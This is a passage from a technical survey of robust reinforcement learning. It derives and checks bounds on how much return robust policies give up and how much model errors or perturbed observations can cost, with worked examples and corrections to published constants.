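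At $\gamma = 0.99$ the shortfall is 0.50. It grows in proportion to the horizon, as in the theorem, but with a very small constant. The robust policy gives up the entire nominal return of 98. So in the example Panaganti and Kalathil use to show the need for robust policies, the loss from robustness is almost 200 times the shortfall that robustness avoids. The rewards here run from about $-1$ to 1, but rescaling them only changes the constant in the theorem.

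The two models in the theorem disagree completely about one transition, so the theorem does not describe small errors. *Online Policy Optimization for Robust MDP* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2022) studies tasks with a fixed number of steps and sets that contain all transition probabilities within a given distance of the nominal ones. In this setting, the nominal policy can have a lower worst-case return than an agent that picks its actions at random, by an amount that does not shrink to zero.

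For small $\sigma$, the total variation bound also limits the shortfall. The fragility gap of the nominal policy is the sum of the value gap and the shortfall, so neither can exceed $\gamma\sigma/((1-\gamma)(1-\gamma+\gamma\sigma))$. A shortfall of the order of the horizon therefore requires an error $\sigma$ at least comparable to $1-\gamma$, which is small when $\gamma$ is close to 1.

At $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\sigma = 0.01$, the risky action has a nominal return of 100 and a worst-case return of 50.3. If the safe alternative gives a reward of 0.99 per step, the robust policy gives up 1 in nominal return and improves the worst case by 48.7. If it gives a reward of 0.503 per step, the robust policy gives up 49.7 and improves the worst case by 0.05. The discount factor, the radius and the bound are the same in both cases, so they don't determine how the sum divides between nominal return given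 up and worst-case improvement.

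## How smooth dynamics and rewards limit the loss in continuous state spaces

The bounds for finite models measure an adversary by how much probability it can move, and they allow all of it to land in the worst state. That is too pessimistic for a robot arm, whose state is a list of positions and speeds. A small model error puts the arm a millimetre off target, which usually lowers the return only slightly. If rewards and dynamics vary smoothly with the state, a bound should depend on how far the adversary can move the arm.

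### Distance instead of probability mass

*Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi, Misra and Littman, 2018) compares an environment that randomly adds or subtracts a number $c_1$ with a model that adds or subtracts $c_2$. If $c_1 = 1$ and $c_2 = 1.001$, the two never produce the same next state from a given starting point, so their total variation distance is 1, the largest possible, and their Kullback-Leibler divergence is infinite. Their Wasserstein distance is $|c_1-c_2| = 0.001$. A set of models defined by total variation distance that is large enough to include this harmless error also includes every other model, so no useful bound can hold over it.

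A Wasserstein ball of order 1 and radius $\delta$ contains every next-state distribution that the adversary can make by moving the nominal probability mass an average distance of at most $\delta$. With $\delta = 0.01$, the adversary can shift every outcome by 0.01, or move 1% of the mass by a distance of 1 and leave the rest alone. The Wasserstein distance of order $q$ averages the $q$-th powers of the distances moved and takes the $q$-th root, which gives long moves more weight. At order 2, moving 1% of the mass by 1 requires a radius of 0.1. A ball of higher order lies inside the ball of order 1 with the same radius, so a bound for order 1 also holds for the higher orders.

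The harm an adversary does can depend on how it spreads its disturbances. When the disturbance enters the dynamics linearly, only its mean matters, so a uniform shift is as harmful as any other disturbance. In a nonlinear example from *Continuous-Time Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Control* (Gim, Yang and Kim, 2026), a designer who considered only uniform shifts would overestimate the system's worst-case speed of recovery by about 36%.

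If the value function $V$ has Lipschitz constant $K$, moving an outcome changes its value by at most $K$ times the distance moved. An adversary that moves outcomes by an average distance of at most $\delta$ can therefore lower the expected value by at most $K\delta$. This bound replaces $\sigma\,\mathrm{span}(V)$ from the finite case, and the remaining problem is to find $K$.

### A bound for Lipschitz rewards and transitions

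Neufeld and Sester (2024), in *Bounding the Difference Between the Values of Robust and Non-Robust Markov Decision Problems*, find it from two properties of the model. Their theorem makes these assumptions:

- The states $x$ form a closed subset of a Euclidean space, and the actions form a compact one.
- The reward $r(x,a,x')$, which may depend on the next state $x'$, has Lipschitz constant $L_r$ in all its arguments. If the state space is unbounded and the distance has order 1, the reward must also be bounded, since otherwise the adversary could send a tiny mass extremely far.
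- At each state and action the adversary chooses from a Wasserstein ball of radius $\delta$. The centre of the ball varies continuously with the state and action, and is Lipschitz if the reward is unbounded.
- The true next-state distribution lies in the ball everywhere and has Lipschitz constant $L_P$: when the state and action together move by a distance $d$, it moves by at most $L_P d$ in Wasserstein distance.
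- The product $\gamma L_P$ is less than 1.

For unbounded rewards, $\gamma$ has a further upper limit that depends on the typical size of the next state and on the units of length. In large enough units, this limit is little stricter than requiring $\gamma$ times the centre's Lipschitz constant to be below 1.

Under these assumptions, when the centre of the ball is the true model, the value gap from any starting state is at most

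$$L_r\,\delta\,(1+\gamma)\sum_{i=0}^{\infty}\gamma^i\sum_{j=0}^{i}L_P^{\,j} \;=\; \frac{L_r\,\delta\,(1+\gamma)}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma L_P)}.$$

The closed form follows because the double sum is the product of two geometric series, one in $\gamma$ and one in $\gamma L_P$. If the centre is the designer's estimate of the true model, the bound doubles, because the true model and the adversary's choice can lie on opposite sides of the centre, $2\delta$ apart. In both cases the true model is in the set, so the same bound applies to the loss from robustness, and the number of dimensions does not appear in it.

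The table gives the factor that multiplies $L_r\delta$ when the ball is centred on the true model.

| γ | $L_P = 0$ | $L_P = 0.5$ | $L_P = 0.9$ | $L_P = 1$ | $L_P = 1.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 19 | 34.5 | 100 | 190 | 1,900 |
| 0.99 | 199 | 394 | 1,826 | 19,900 | no bound |

When $L_P$ is well below 1, the dynamics pull nearby states together, so a displacement soon fades and the bound grows linearly with the horizon. At $L_P = 1$, displacements persist and the bound grows quadratically.

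### Why the bound holds

The proof applies the Bellman equation repeatedly to a starting guess, separately under the true transitions and the adversary's worst ones, and tracks two numbers.

One is the Lipschitz constant of the nominal iterates. Take two states $x$ and $y$ and give both the same action. A coupling is a joint distribution that pairs the next states from $x$ with those from $y$, and the best coupling keeps the average distance within a pair to $L_P|x-y|$. The immediate reward then differs by at most $L_r|x-y|$ because of the current states and $L_rL_P|x-y|$ because of the next ones. If the previous iterate had Lipschitz constant $K_{n-1}$, the continuation adds $\gamma K_{n-1}L_P|x-y|$. Maximising over actions cannot widen the difference, since both states have the same actions available. Hence

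$$K_n \le L_r(1+L_P) + \gamma L_P K_{n-1}.$$

As $\gamma L_P < 1$, the constants settle at or below $K = L_r(1+L_P)/(1-\gamma L_P)$.

The other number is the largest difference $D_n$ between the two sequences of iterates. Now there is one state, one action, and two next-state distributions at most $\delta$ apart. A coupling of these costs at most $L_r\delta$ in immediate reward and $\gamma K\delta$ in continuation value, and the difference left from the previous iterate adds $\gamma D_{n-1}$. By induction the limit satisfies

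$$D \le \frac{(L_r+\gamma K)\,\delta}{1-\gamma},$$

and substituting $K$ gives the theorem.

If the reward depends only on the current state and action, the same steps give the smaller bound $\gamma L_r\delta/((1-\gamma)(1-\gamma L_P))$. Asadi and colleagues had proved this bound for a single action and shown that linear deterministic dynamics with a linear reward attain it. The bound also covers finite state spaces. If every pair of different states is at distance 1, the Wasserstein distance of order 1 equals the total variation distance, and neither Lipschitz constant can exceed 1 for rewards between 0 and 1. The bound then becomes the familiar $\gamma\sigma/(1-\gamma)^2$.

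The linear example attains the bound on the value gap but loses no return to robustness, because it has only one action. With a second action, the loss can be similar in size to the gap. Suppose the next state is always 0.5 in the true model. An exposed action gives a reward equal to the next state, and a sure action gives a reward of 0.491. At $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the exposed action has a nominal return of 5 and a worst-case return of 4.9, while the sure action returns 4.91. The robust policy takes the sure action and gives up 0.09. Here $L_r = 1$ and $L_P = 0$, so the bound is 0.19.

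### Betting on ten coins

In Neufeld and Sester's example, an agent repeatedly tosses ten fair coins. Before each toss, it can bet that the number of heads will be higher than last time, bet that it will be lower, or not bet. It wins 1 if a bet is right and loses 1 if it is wrong, but the reward is 0 if the number stays the same. The state is the last number of heads. One more head changes the reward by at most 1, so $L_r = 1$, and each toss is independent of the last, so $L_P = 0$. With $\gamma = 0.45$, the bound is $1.45\,\delta/0.55$, or about $2.64\,\delta$.

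Neufeld and Sester plot this line against value gaps computed with a robust learning algorithm. For small $\delta$ and distance of order 1, one can also work out the gap by hand, by finding the most damaging one-head shift in each state and using these shifts in the Bellman equation. The gap is about $0.80\,\delta$ when the last toss showed five heads and $1.59\,\delta$ when it showed none, so the bound is too large by a factor of between 1.7 and 3.3. The bound assumes that a shift lowers both the payoff of the current bet and the value of the next state. In this game the two effects often oppose each other, because a shift that makes a bet on more heads less likely to win can also push the count away from five, and the next bet is easier to win when the count is further from five.

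The loss from robustness is zero for every $\delta$ up to 0.45. After four heads, betting on more heads has an expected gain of $462/1024$, or 0.451, and the best bet gains more after any number further from five. Since the reward changes by at most 1 per head, the adversary can lower this gain by at most $\delta$. When $\delta$ is below 0.451, the agent therefore makes the same bets as it would without an adversary, except after five heads, where a bet has no expected gain anyway. At $\delta = 0.45$ the bound still allows a loss of 1.19, while the nominal return never exceeds 1.39.

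### When small displacements grow

If $\gamma L_P$ exceeds 1, the recursion for $K_n$ diverges, and the value function may have no Lipschitz constant at all. Wang and Blanchet (2026), in *Lipschitz Regularity in Wasserstein Robust Stochastic Optimal Control*, give a simple example. The state $x$ lies between 0 and 1, there is one action, and the next state is $\min(2x,1)$, so $L_P = 2$. Choose an exponent $\beta$ between 0 and 1 and set $\gamma = 2^{-\beta}$. The reward is zero up to $x = 1/2$ and $x^\beta - 2^{-\beta}$ above it, which is a Lipschitz function. The value function is

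$$V(x) = x^\beta,$$

because a small $x$ needs about $\log_2(1/x)$ doublings to reach the rewards, and discounting over that many steps multiplies them by $x^\beta$. This function is infinitely steep at 0.

Suppose an adversary moves the state back by $\delta$ at every step, with $\delta$ at most $1/2$. An agent that starts at $x = \delta$ would move to $2\delta$, but the adversary returns it to $\delta$ every time. The agent never earns any reward, so the value gap at $x = \delta$ is $\delta^\beta$. With $\beta = 1/2$ and $\delta = 0.0001$, the gap is 0.01, a hundred times $\delta$. From $x = 1$, the same adversary lowers the return by only about $1.2\,\delta$, because the value function is not steep there.

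Since there is only one action, this example has a value gap but no loss from robustness. A loss appears if we add an action that pays 0.0003 and sends the state to 0, where the agent can take it again. At $x = \delta = 0.0001$ the robust policy takes this new action, because the original action is worth nothing in the worst case. The robust policy's nominal return is then 0.001, while the best nominal return is 0.01, so it gives up 90% of that return to guard against an error of one part in ten thousand.

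How bad can this get in general? Harder and Peitz (2024), in *On the continuity and smoothness of the value function in reinforcement learning*, study the value function of a fixed policy under which the distance between two trajectories grows by a factor of at most $L$ per step. If $\gamma L < 1$ and the reward is Lipschitz, so is the value function. Otherwise, two trajectories that start a distance $d$ apart need at least $\log(D/d)/\log L$ steps to separate by the full diameter $D$ of the state space. By then discounting has reduced what remains by a factor of $(d/D)^\beta$, where

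$$\beta = \frac{\log(1/\gamma)}{\log L}.$$

For $\gamma L > 1$, the values of two states therefore differ by at most a constant $A$ times $d^\beta$, a property called Hölder continuity. In Wang and Blanchet's example, the formula gives exactly their $\beta$. Replacing $K\delta$ with $A\delta^\beta$ in the one-step argument bounds the value gap by $\gamma A\delta^\beta/(1-\gamma)$, provided the policy is the nominal optimal one. The gap still goes to zero as $\delta$ does, but perhaps very slowly. At $\gamma = 0.99$ and $L = 1.1$, the exponent is 0.105, and halving the bound requires a radius about 700 times smaller.

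*Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization* (2023) expresses the same threshold through the Lyapunov exponent, the long-run rate at which nearby trajectories separate. It proves that the value function is Lipschitz when this exponent is below $-\log\gamma$. According to *Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient* (2025), the exponent is typically positive in many continuous-control environments. A positive exponent can still meet the condition, but at $\gamma = 0.99$ the distance between trajectories must grow by less than about 1% per step.

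These results concern the dynamics under a particular policy, whereas $L_P$ in Neufeld and Sester's theorem compares two states under the same action, so they can give a bound when the theorem does not. Suppose the next state is $1.1x + a$ plus noise, with $\gamma = 0.99$. Then $\gamma L_P$ is at least 1.089 and the theorem does not apply. But if the nominal optimal policy is $a = -0.6x$, the next state is $0.5x$ plus noise, and differences between states halve at every step. The nominal policy's fragility gap, which limits the loss from robustness, depends only on the dynamics under that policy. If the reward depends on the current state and action with a Lipschitz constant of 1 in each, it changes by at most 1.6 per unit of $x$ under this policy, and the gap is at most about $314\,\delta$. A system that is unstable on its own can therefore have a modest bound if the nominal optimal policy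 stabilises it.

For continuous time, Gim and colleagues consider a cost with Lipschitz constant $L_c$, a discount rate $\rho$, and dynamics under which displacements grow at a rate of at most $L_F$. Integrating the discounted growth gives the value function a Lipschitz constant of $L_c/(\rho - L_F)$, which is finite only if the discount rate exceeds the growth rate. The difference $\rho - L_F$ replaces the product in the discrete-time bound. Under the same condition, they also show that changing the ball's radius or moving its centre changes the robust value by at most a constant times the sum of the two changes. A designer who estimates the distribution of disturbances from data can therefore convert a confidence radius for that distribution into an error bar on the value.

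### Worst-case values are smoother than nominal ones

Wang and Blanchet's main theorem concerns the worst-case value function, and it may come as a surprise after their example. If rewards and transitions are Lipschitz, the best worst-case value function is Lipschitz for every positive $\delta$, whether or not $\gamma L_P$ is below 1. (On unbounded state spaces the constant may grow with the state.) For rewards between 0 and 1 and distance of order 1, their argument gives

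$$|V_\delta(x)-V_\delta(y)| \le \Big(L_r + \frac{L_P}{(1-\gamma)\,\delta}\Big)|x-y|.$$

For a fixed state and action, the lowest expected value that the adversary can reach depends on its radius. The adversary makes its most damaging moves first, so equal increases in the radius lower this value by less and less. The value starts at no more than $1/(1-\gamma)$ and cannot fall below 0, so at radius $\delta$ it falls at a rate of at most $1/((1-\gamma)\delta)$. Moving from state $x$ to a nearby state $y$ shifts the centre of the ball by at most $L_P|x-y|$, so the old ball fits inside a ball around the new centre whose radius is larger by that amount. The change of state therefore changes the lowest expected value by no more than that increase in radius could, which the bound on the rate limits. This limit does not depend on the Lipschitz constant of the continuation value, so the constant does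 not compound from step to step.

This result depends on the adversary's freedom to split probability mass. In the doubling example, an adversary that had to shift every outcome by at most $\delta$ could not quite hold back an agent just above $x = \delta$, and the worst-case value function would be infinitely steep at $\delta$ instead of at 0. An adversary limited only on average can hold back most of the mass and let a small fraction go, so the value rises linearly at first. For this reason, Wang and Blanchet assume a distance of finite order, and their constant gets worse as the order rises. They prove a similar result for an adversary that perturbs the random noise driving the dynamics, provided that a small change in the noise can have the same effect as a small change of state.

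Kullback-Leibler balls do not smooth the value function. Their adversary can only reweight outcomes that are possible under the nominal model, and in the doubling example there is only one. The worst-case value function therefore remains $x^\beta$, and the value gap is zero. The Wasserstein adversary smooths the function because it can replace an outcome with a worse one nearby.

The smoothness helps an algorithm approximate and learn $V_\delta$ by interpolating between states, but it doesn't bound the return that a robust policy gives up. Multiplying the Lipschitz constant by $\delta$, as in the one-step argument, leaves a term $L_P/(1-\gamma)$ that does not shrink with the radius. The doubling example satisfies the theorem and still has a value gap of $\delta^\beta$.

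### Two conditions called smoothness

Papers on robust learning also use a different definition of smooth dynamics. Bukharin, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial Regularization*, measure the change in next-state probabilities with the L1 distance, which is twice the total variation distance, and require

$$\|P(\cdot\mid x,a)-P(\cdot\mid y,a)\|_1 \le L_P|x-y|.$$

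For rewards between $-1$ and 1, they prove that the action-value function of any policy is Lipschitz in the state with constant

$$L_Q = L_r + \frac{\gamma L_P}{1-\gamma}.$$

The proof takes one step. The rewards at $x$ and $y$ differ by at most $L_r|x-y|$, and the next-state probabilities, which multiply values no larger than $1/(1-\gamma)$, differ by at most $L_P|x-y|$ in total. The formula is finite for every $L_P$ and every $\gamma$ below 1, whereas under the Wasserstein condition the corresponding constant exists only if $\gamma L_P < 1$.

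This is because the L1 condition restricts the dynamics far more. Under deterministic dynamics, if two starting states lead to different next states, their next-state distributions are at an L1 distance of 2, however close the starting states are. No finite $L_P$ therefore satisfies the condition unless the next state does not depend on the current one. Bukharin and colleagues motivate their definition with physical simulators such as MuJoCo and the Pendulum task. The steps of these simulators are normally deterministic, so they can be smooth in the Wasserstein sense but fail the L1 condition.

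Noise makes the dynamics satisfy the L1 condition. If the next state is a function of $x$ with Lipschitz constant $L$ plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\tau$ in one dimension, the L1 constant is about $0.8L/\tau$. With $L = 2$, $\tau = 0.01$, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $L_r = 1$, the L1 constant is about 160 and $L_Q$ is about 1,440. The Wasserstein condition gives no bound in this case because $\gamma L = 1.8$, which exceeds 1. With $L = 0.5$, the L1 condition gives an $L_Q$ of about 360, while the Wasserstein condition gives only about 1.8 for rewards that depend on the current state and action.

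Harder and Peitz show that for the chaotic map $4x(1-x)$ with reward $x$ and any discount factor of at least $1/2$, the value function is nowhere differentiable. Even a little Gaussian noise added at every step makes it differentiable, whatever the underlying dynamics, as long as the reward is bounded and differentiable. They illustrate this with a standard deviation of 0.01.

The same one-step argument shows that a finite $L_Q$ also limits the loss under a Wasserstein adversary to at most $\gamma L_Q\delta/(1-\gamma)$, which is linear in the adversary's displacement $\delta$. In the example with $L = 2$, this bound is about $13,000\,\delta$. Returns range from $-10$ to 10, so the loss can never exceed 20, and the bound is informative only when $\delta$ is below about 0.0015, or 15% of the standard deviation of the noise already in the system.

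### Exact rates for small perturbations

Lipschitz constants depend on where the dynamics and rewards change fastest, and the agent may never visit those states. For a small perturbation radius, one can instead compute the rate at which the optimal value changes with the radius. *Sensitivity of multiperiod optimization problems with respect to the adapted Wasserstein distance* (Bartl and Wiesel, 2022) computes this rate for problems with $T$ steps, in which the adversary perturbs the distribution of the whole path $X_1,\dots,X_T$.

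The ordinary Wasserstein distance is unsuitable for comparing whole paths because it ignores what the agent knows at each step. Suppose that $X_1$ is 0 and $X_2$ is 1 or $-1$ with equal probability. In a second process, $X_1$ is 0.001 or $-0.001$ with equal probability, and $X_2$ is 1 or $-1$ with the same sign as $X_1$. The distance between the two processes is only 0.001, but an agent that bets on $X_2$ after seeing $X_1$ wins nothing on average in the first and wins every time in the second. The adapted Wasserstein distance allows only couplings that match the processes step by step, without using information from either one's future. Such a coupling cannot ensure that the two values of $X_2$ match, so the distance at order 1 is 1.001. A rectangular ball like Neufeld and Sester's avoids the problem because the adversary perturbs one transition at a time and the agent sees each state as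 it occurs.

Let $f(X,a)$ be the cost of a path under controls $a$, and let $a^*$ be the optimal controls. For a ball of order 2 and radius $\delta$ in the adapted distance, the worst optimal cost exceeds the nominal one by

$$\delta\,\Big(\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\mathbb{E}[\partial_{x_t}f(X,a^*)\mid X_1,\dots,X_t]\big)^2\Big]\Big)^{1/2}$$

plus terms that are negligible for small $\delta$. The inner expectation is how much a nudge to the state at time $t$ is expected to cost, given what has happened so far. The theorem requires a cost that is differentiable in the path and strongly convex in the controls, and controls with a fixed bound. If the cost is simply the sum of ten states, the rate is $\sqrt{10}$, or 3.16. Here $\delta$ is a budget for the whole path, so an adversary that shifts all ten states by 0.01 uses up 0.0316 and adds 0.1 to the cost.

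Bartl and Wiesel let the agent choose its controls after the adversary has fixed the distribution, so their rate is a lower bound on the rate for a robust agent, which must commit first. They leave that case open. *Policy Gradient Learning for Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes under Wasserstein Ambiguity* treats an agent that commits first, with rectangular balls and a finite horizon, but it takes derivatives with respect to the policy, for use in training.

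*Higher-Order Sensitivity Analysis of Wasserstein and Adapted Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Problems* (Sauldubois, 2026) computes the next term, proportional to $\delta^2$, for both the ordinary and the adapted distance. The paper also cites a result by Fiechtner and Blanchet on a version of the problem that minimises regret, the shortfall from the best decision for each distribution. In that version, the first-order term vanishes at the nominal optimum, so the second-order term becomes the leading one.

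The loss from robustness can behave the same way when actions are continuous. Suppose an agent chooses an exposure $a$ to a risky asset and earns $a - a^2/2$, and an adversary can reduce the asset's mean return from 1 to $1-\delta$. The nominal policy chooses $a = 1$ and earns 0.5. The robust policy chooses $a = 1-\delta$, and its worst-case return is $(1-\delta)^2/2$. The value gap is $\delta - \delta^2/2$, but the loss is $\delta^2/2$ because the nominal return is almost flat near its peak. At $\delta = 0.1$, the gap is 0.095 and the loss is 0.005. The agent gave up 0.09 at a radius of 0.01 in the earlier choice between the exposed action and the sure one, where it could not adjust gradually.

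## How a policy's sensitivity to its observations bounds its loss under attack

The bounds so far describe adversaries that act on the world. An adversary that acts only on the sensors is weaker, because it can do harm only by changing the action the policy chooses. For example, a false position reading does not move a car, but it makes the driver steer toward the wrong place. If the policy's actions change little when its observations change, the harm is limited, even if the dynamics and rewards are not smooth.

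### An adversary that changes only what the agent sees

In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) call this setting the state-adversarial Markov decision process. The adversary may replace the true state $s$ with any $\hat s$ in a set $B(s)$, which here contains all states within $\varepsilon$ of $s$ in each coordinate. The policy acts on $\hat s$, while the reward and the next state still depend on $s$. Since $B(s)$ contains $s$, the value gap still limits the loss from robustness.

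For a fixed policy, the adversary faces an ordinary decision problem in which its "actions" are the false observations. The policy's worst-case value $V_U$ solves

$$V_U(s) = \min_{\hat s\in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a\mid \hat s)\Big[r(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V_U(s')\Big],$$

and repeated substitution finds it. Finding the best policy is harder, partly because no single policy need be best from every starting state.

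A three-state example from the paper shows how much return an attack can remove. In each state the agent can stay or move on to the next. The reward is 1 for moving in state 1 and for staying in states 2 and 3, and 0 otherwise. The adversary may show the agent any state in place of the true one. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the best nominal policy has a return of 100 without an attack. If the adversary shows state 2 when the agent is in state 1, and state 1 when the agent is in state 2 or 3, this policy always picks the wrong action and its return falls to 0. A policy that chooses between the two actions with equal probability in every state has an expected return of 50 with or without the attack.

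### From action probabilities to returns

An attack $\nu$ turns $\pi$ into another policy, $\pi_\nu(\cdot\mid s) = \pi(\cdot\mid\nu(s))$, which acts in the undisturbed environment. The fragility gap is therefore a difference in return between two ordinary policies. Let $D$ be the largest total variation distance between $\pi(\cdot\mid s)$ and $\pi(\cdot\mid\hat s)$ over all states and permitted false observations, and let $R_{\max}$ be the largest reward in absolute size. If $G(s)$ is the value that the attack removes from state $s$, the two Bellman equations give

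$$G(s) = \sum_a\big(\pi(a\mid s)-\pi_\nu(a\mid s)\big)\,Q^\pi(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\nu}\big[G(s')\big].$$

The sum is the cost of acting on one false observation and behaving normally afterwards. It is at most $D$ times the range of the action-values in $s$, and they all lie between $-R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ and $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. The recursion then adds another factor of the horizon, as it did for errors in transition probabilities:

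$$G\ \le\ \frac{2R_{\max}D}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The theorem of Zhang and colleagues has the same form with a slightly smaller constant:

$$G\ \le\ 2\Big[1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big]R_{\max}\,D.$$

Their proof uses a general bound from *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held, Tamar and Abbeel, 2017) on the difference between two policies' returns. The bound adds two terms, one for the change in immediate reward in the states the policy normally visits and one for the change in which states it visits. Andam and colleagues point out that the 2020 proof dropped a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ from the immediate-reward term. With the factor restored, the two terms add up to $2R_{\max}D/(1-\gamma)^2$.

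This small error makes the printed theorem false in some cases. Suppose a good action gives a reward of 1 and keeps the agent in place, while a bad one gives $-1$ and leads to an absorbing state with a reward of $-1$ at every step. The policy always takes the good action when it observes the true state, and takes the bad one with probability 0.01 when it observes the false state. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the attack reduces the return by 1.835, which exceeds the printed bound of 1.82 but not the corrected bound of 2.

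### What the bound can guarantee at long horizons

At $\gamma = 0.99$ the original constant is $19{,}802\,R_{\max}$ and the corrected one is $20{,}000\,R_{\max}$. Returns lie between $-100R_{\max}$ and $100R_{\max}$, so no gap can exceed $200R_{\max}$, and the theorem is informative only under the strict condition that $D$ is below about 0.01. For a policy that adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1 to a single action, this means that no permitted false observation can move the mean action by more than 0.0025.

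Part of this constant is unavoidable. Changing the agent's action probabilities by $D$ does the same as letting an adversary take over its actions with probability $D$, so Lobel and Parr's argument from shared probability applies. It gives a worst case of

$$\frac{2R_{\max}D}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma+\gamma D)},$$

which the example with the absorbing state attains.

| Largest total variation $D$ | Corrected linear bound | Exact worst case |
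|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 2 | 1.98 |
| 0.001 | 20 | 18.2 |
| 0.01 | 200 | 100.5 |
| 0.1 | 2,000 | 183.5 |
| 1 | 20,000 | 200 |

The figures are for $\gamma = 0.99$ and $R_{\max} = 1$. As with errors in transition probabilities, the squared horizon factor is unavoidable only when $D$ is much smaller than $1-\gamma$.

A more useful way to tighten the bound is to account for how much the choice of action matters in each state. Total variation counts every change of action equally, including changes that hardly affect return. The derivation needs only the range of the action-values within a state, which may be far smaller than $2R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ if the agent can correct a wrong action at the next step. If action-values never differ by more than 1 within a state, the gap at $D = 0.01$ is at most $D/(1-\gamma) = 1$, instead of 200.

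For a policy that always picks the action with the highest score, $D$ is either 0 or 1, so the theorem gives a perfect guarantee or none. The case with no guarantee does occur. Zhang and colleagues trained an agent of this kind that won the video game Pong by 21 points, but lost by 21 when they changed each pixel by at most 1/255 of its range.

*Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations* (Nie, Ji and colleagues, 2024) works with the scores instead of the probabilities. Its network architecture ensures that no score changes by more than $\varepsilon$ when each coordinate of the input changes by at most $\varepsilon$. If the best action's score leads the runner-up's by more than $2\varepsilon$, no attack of this size can change the choice, and if this holds in every state the agent visits, the fragility gap is zero. The best action can't have such a lead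 in every possible state unless the policy always chooses the same action or the state space is disconnected. Scores vary continuously, so the top two must tie somewhere between a region where one action scores highest and a region where another does.

### Smooth policies and the norms of their layers

A bound for one policy becomes a bound for a class of policies if every member responds to its input at a limited rate. Bukharin and colleagues call a policy $L_\pi$-smooth if

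$$\|\pi(\cdot\mid s)-\pi(\cdot\mid s')\|_1\le L_\pi\|s-s'\|,$$

where the L1 distance on the left is twice the total variation distance. For rewards between $-1$ and 1, they prove that false observations within $\varepsilon$ cost such a policy at most

$$\frac{2L_\pi\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

even if the adversary changes its strategy from step to step. Unlike their result on smooth value functions, this one assumes nothing about the smoothness of rewards or transitions. The stated bound is also twice as large as it needs to be. Since $D\le L_\pi\varepsilon/2$, the derivation above gives $L_\pi\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$, and the terms in their own proof add up to the same figure.

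Even with the smaller bound, guaranteeing a small loss requires a very flat policy. At $\gamma = 0.99$, guaranteeing that attacks with $\varepsilon = 0.05$ reduce return by no more than 10, out of a possible 200, requires $L_\pi$ to be at most 0.02. The probability of an action can then change by at most one percentage point between two states a unit apart. At $\gamma = 0.9$, limiting the loss to the same fraction of the possible range allows a change of ten percentage points. The next section covers how much nominal return a policy gives up by being this flat.

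For neural networks, $L_\pi$ depends on the weights. A feedforward network alternates weight matrices with simple functions such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A matrix stretches the distance between two inputs by at most its spectral norm, and ReLU does not stretch it at all, so the product of the spectral norms limits how far the output can move. Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness*, replace each spectral norm with the smaller of two upper bounds on it. One is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The other is the square root of the largest row sum times the largest column sum, both taken over absolute weights. If $M$ is the product of these bounds over the layers, then

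$$D\le\frac{M\varepsilon}{\tau\sqrt{2\pi}}\quad\text{(Gaussian)},\qquad D\le\frac{\sqrt2}{4}M\varepsilon\quad\text{(softmax)}.$$

The Gaussian policy adds noise of standard deviation $\tau$ to the network's output, and the softmax policy exponentiates and normalises the outputs to get action probabilities. In the formulas, $\pi$ is the number, not the policy. The paper gives $1/4$ for the softmax constant, which is too small. With two equally likely actions, raising one score by a small $h$ and lowering the other by $h$ changes each probability by about $h/2$. The change in scores has length $\sqrt2\,h$, so the ratio is about $0.35$. Distances in these formulas are Euclidean, so if the adversary can alter each of $n$ coordinates by up to $\varepsilon$, the radius is $\varepsilon\sqrt n$.

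Pedley and colleagues used $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\tau = 0.1$. For Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot with 17-number observations, they used $\varepsilon = 0.05$. The bound is informative for this task only if $M$ is below about 0.012. Their networks have hidden layers of 256 units and start from orthogonal matrices. An orthogonal matrix of that size has a spectral norm of 1 but typically contributes a factor of about 14 to $M$, and the remaining layers seem unlikely to offset this enough to bring $M$ below 0.012.

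### What removing weights does to the bound

The bound uses $M$ instead of the spectral norms because $M$ depends only on the sizes of the weights. Pruning, which sets some weights to zero, therefore cannot raise $M$ or the bound on the fragility gap. This is the main theorem of Pedley and colleagues, and it is correct.

Their title does not follow from it, because a policy with a tighter bound can be less robust. Suppose a network has one input and two hidden ReLU units, each of which receives the input with weight 1. The output is the first unit minus the second, which is always zero, so the policy is constant and no false observation can hurt it. Removing the second unit's output weight makes the output equal to the input whenever the input is positive. This lowers $M$ from 2 to 1.41 but raises the network's true Lipschitz constant from 0 to 1.

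A further theorem sets the possible gain in robustness against what pruning costs. Let $\pi$ be the unpruned policy, $\pi'$ the pruned one, $\Delta$ the vector of removed weights, and $\bar\pi$ any policy chosen for comparison. Then

$$J_0(\bar\pi)-J_U(\pi')\ \le\ \big[J_0(\bar\pi)-J_0(\pi)\big] + \alpha c\,S\,\|\Delta\| + \alpha c\,M'\varepsilon.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the original constant of Zhang and colleagues, $c$ is the Gaussian or softmax constant, $M'$ is the pruned network's product of norms, and $S$ measures how sensitive the outputs are to the weights along the path from $\pi$ to $\pi'$. The left-hand side splits into the unpruned policy's existing shortfall, the nominal return that pruning removes, and the pruned policy's fragility gap. The formula supports removing the smallest weights first, since that keeps $\|\Delta\|$ small. It can't predict the best amount of pruning, because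 both terms that pruning changes are multiplied by 19,802.

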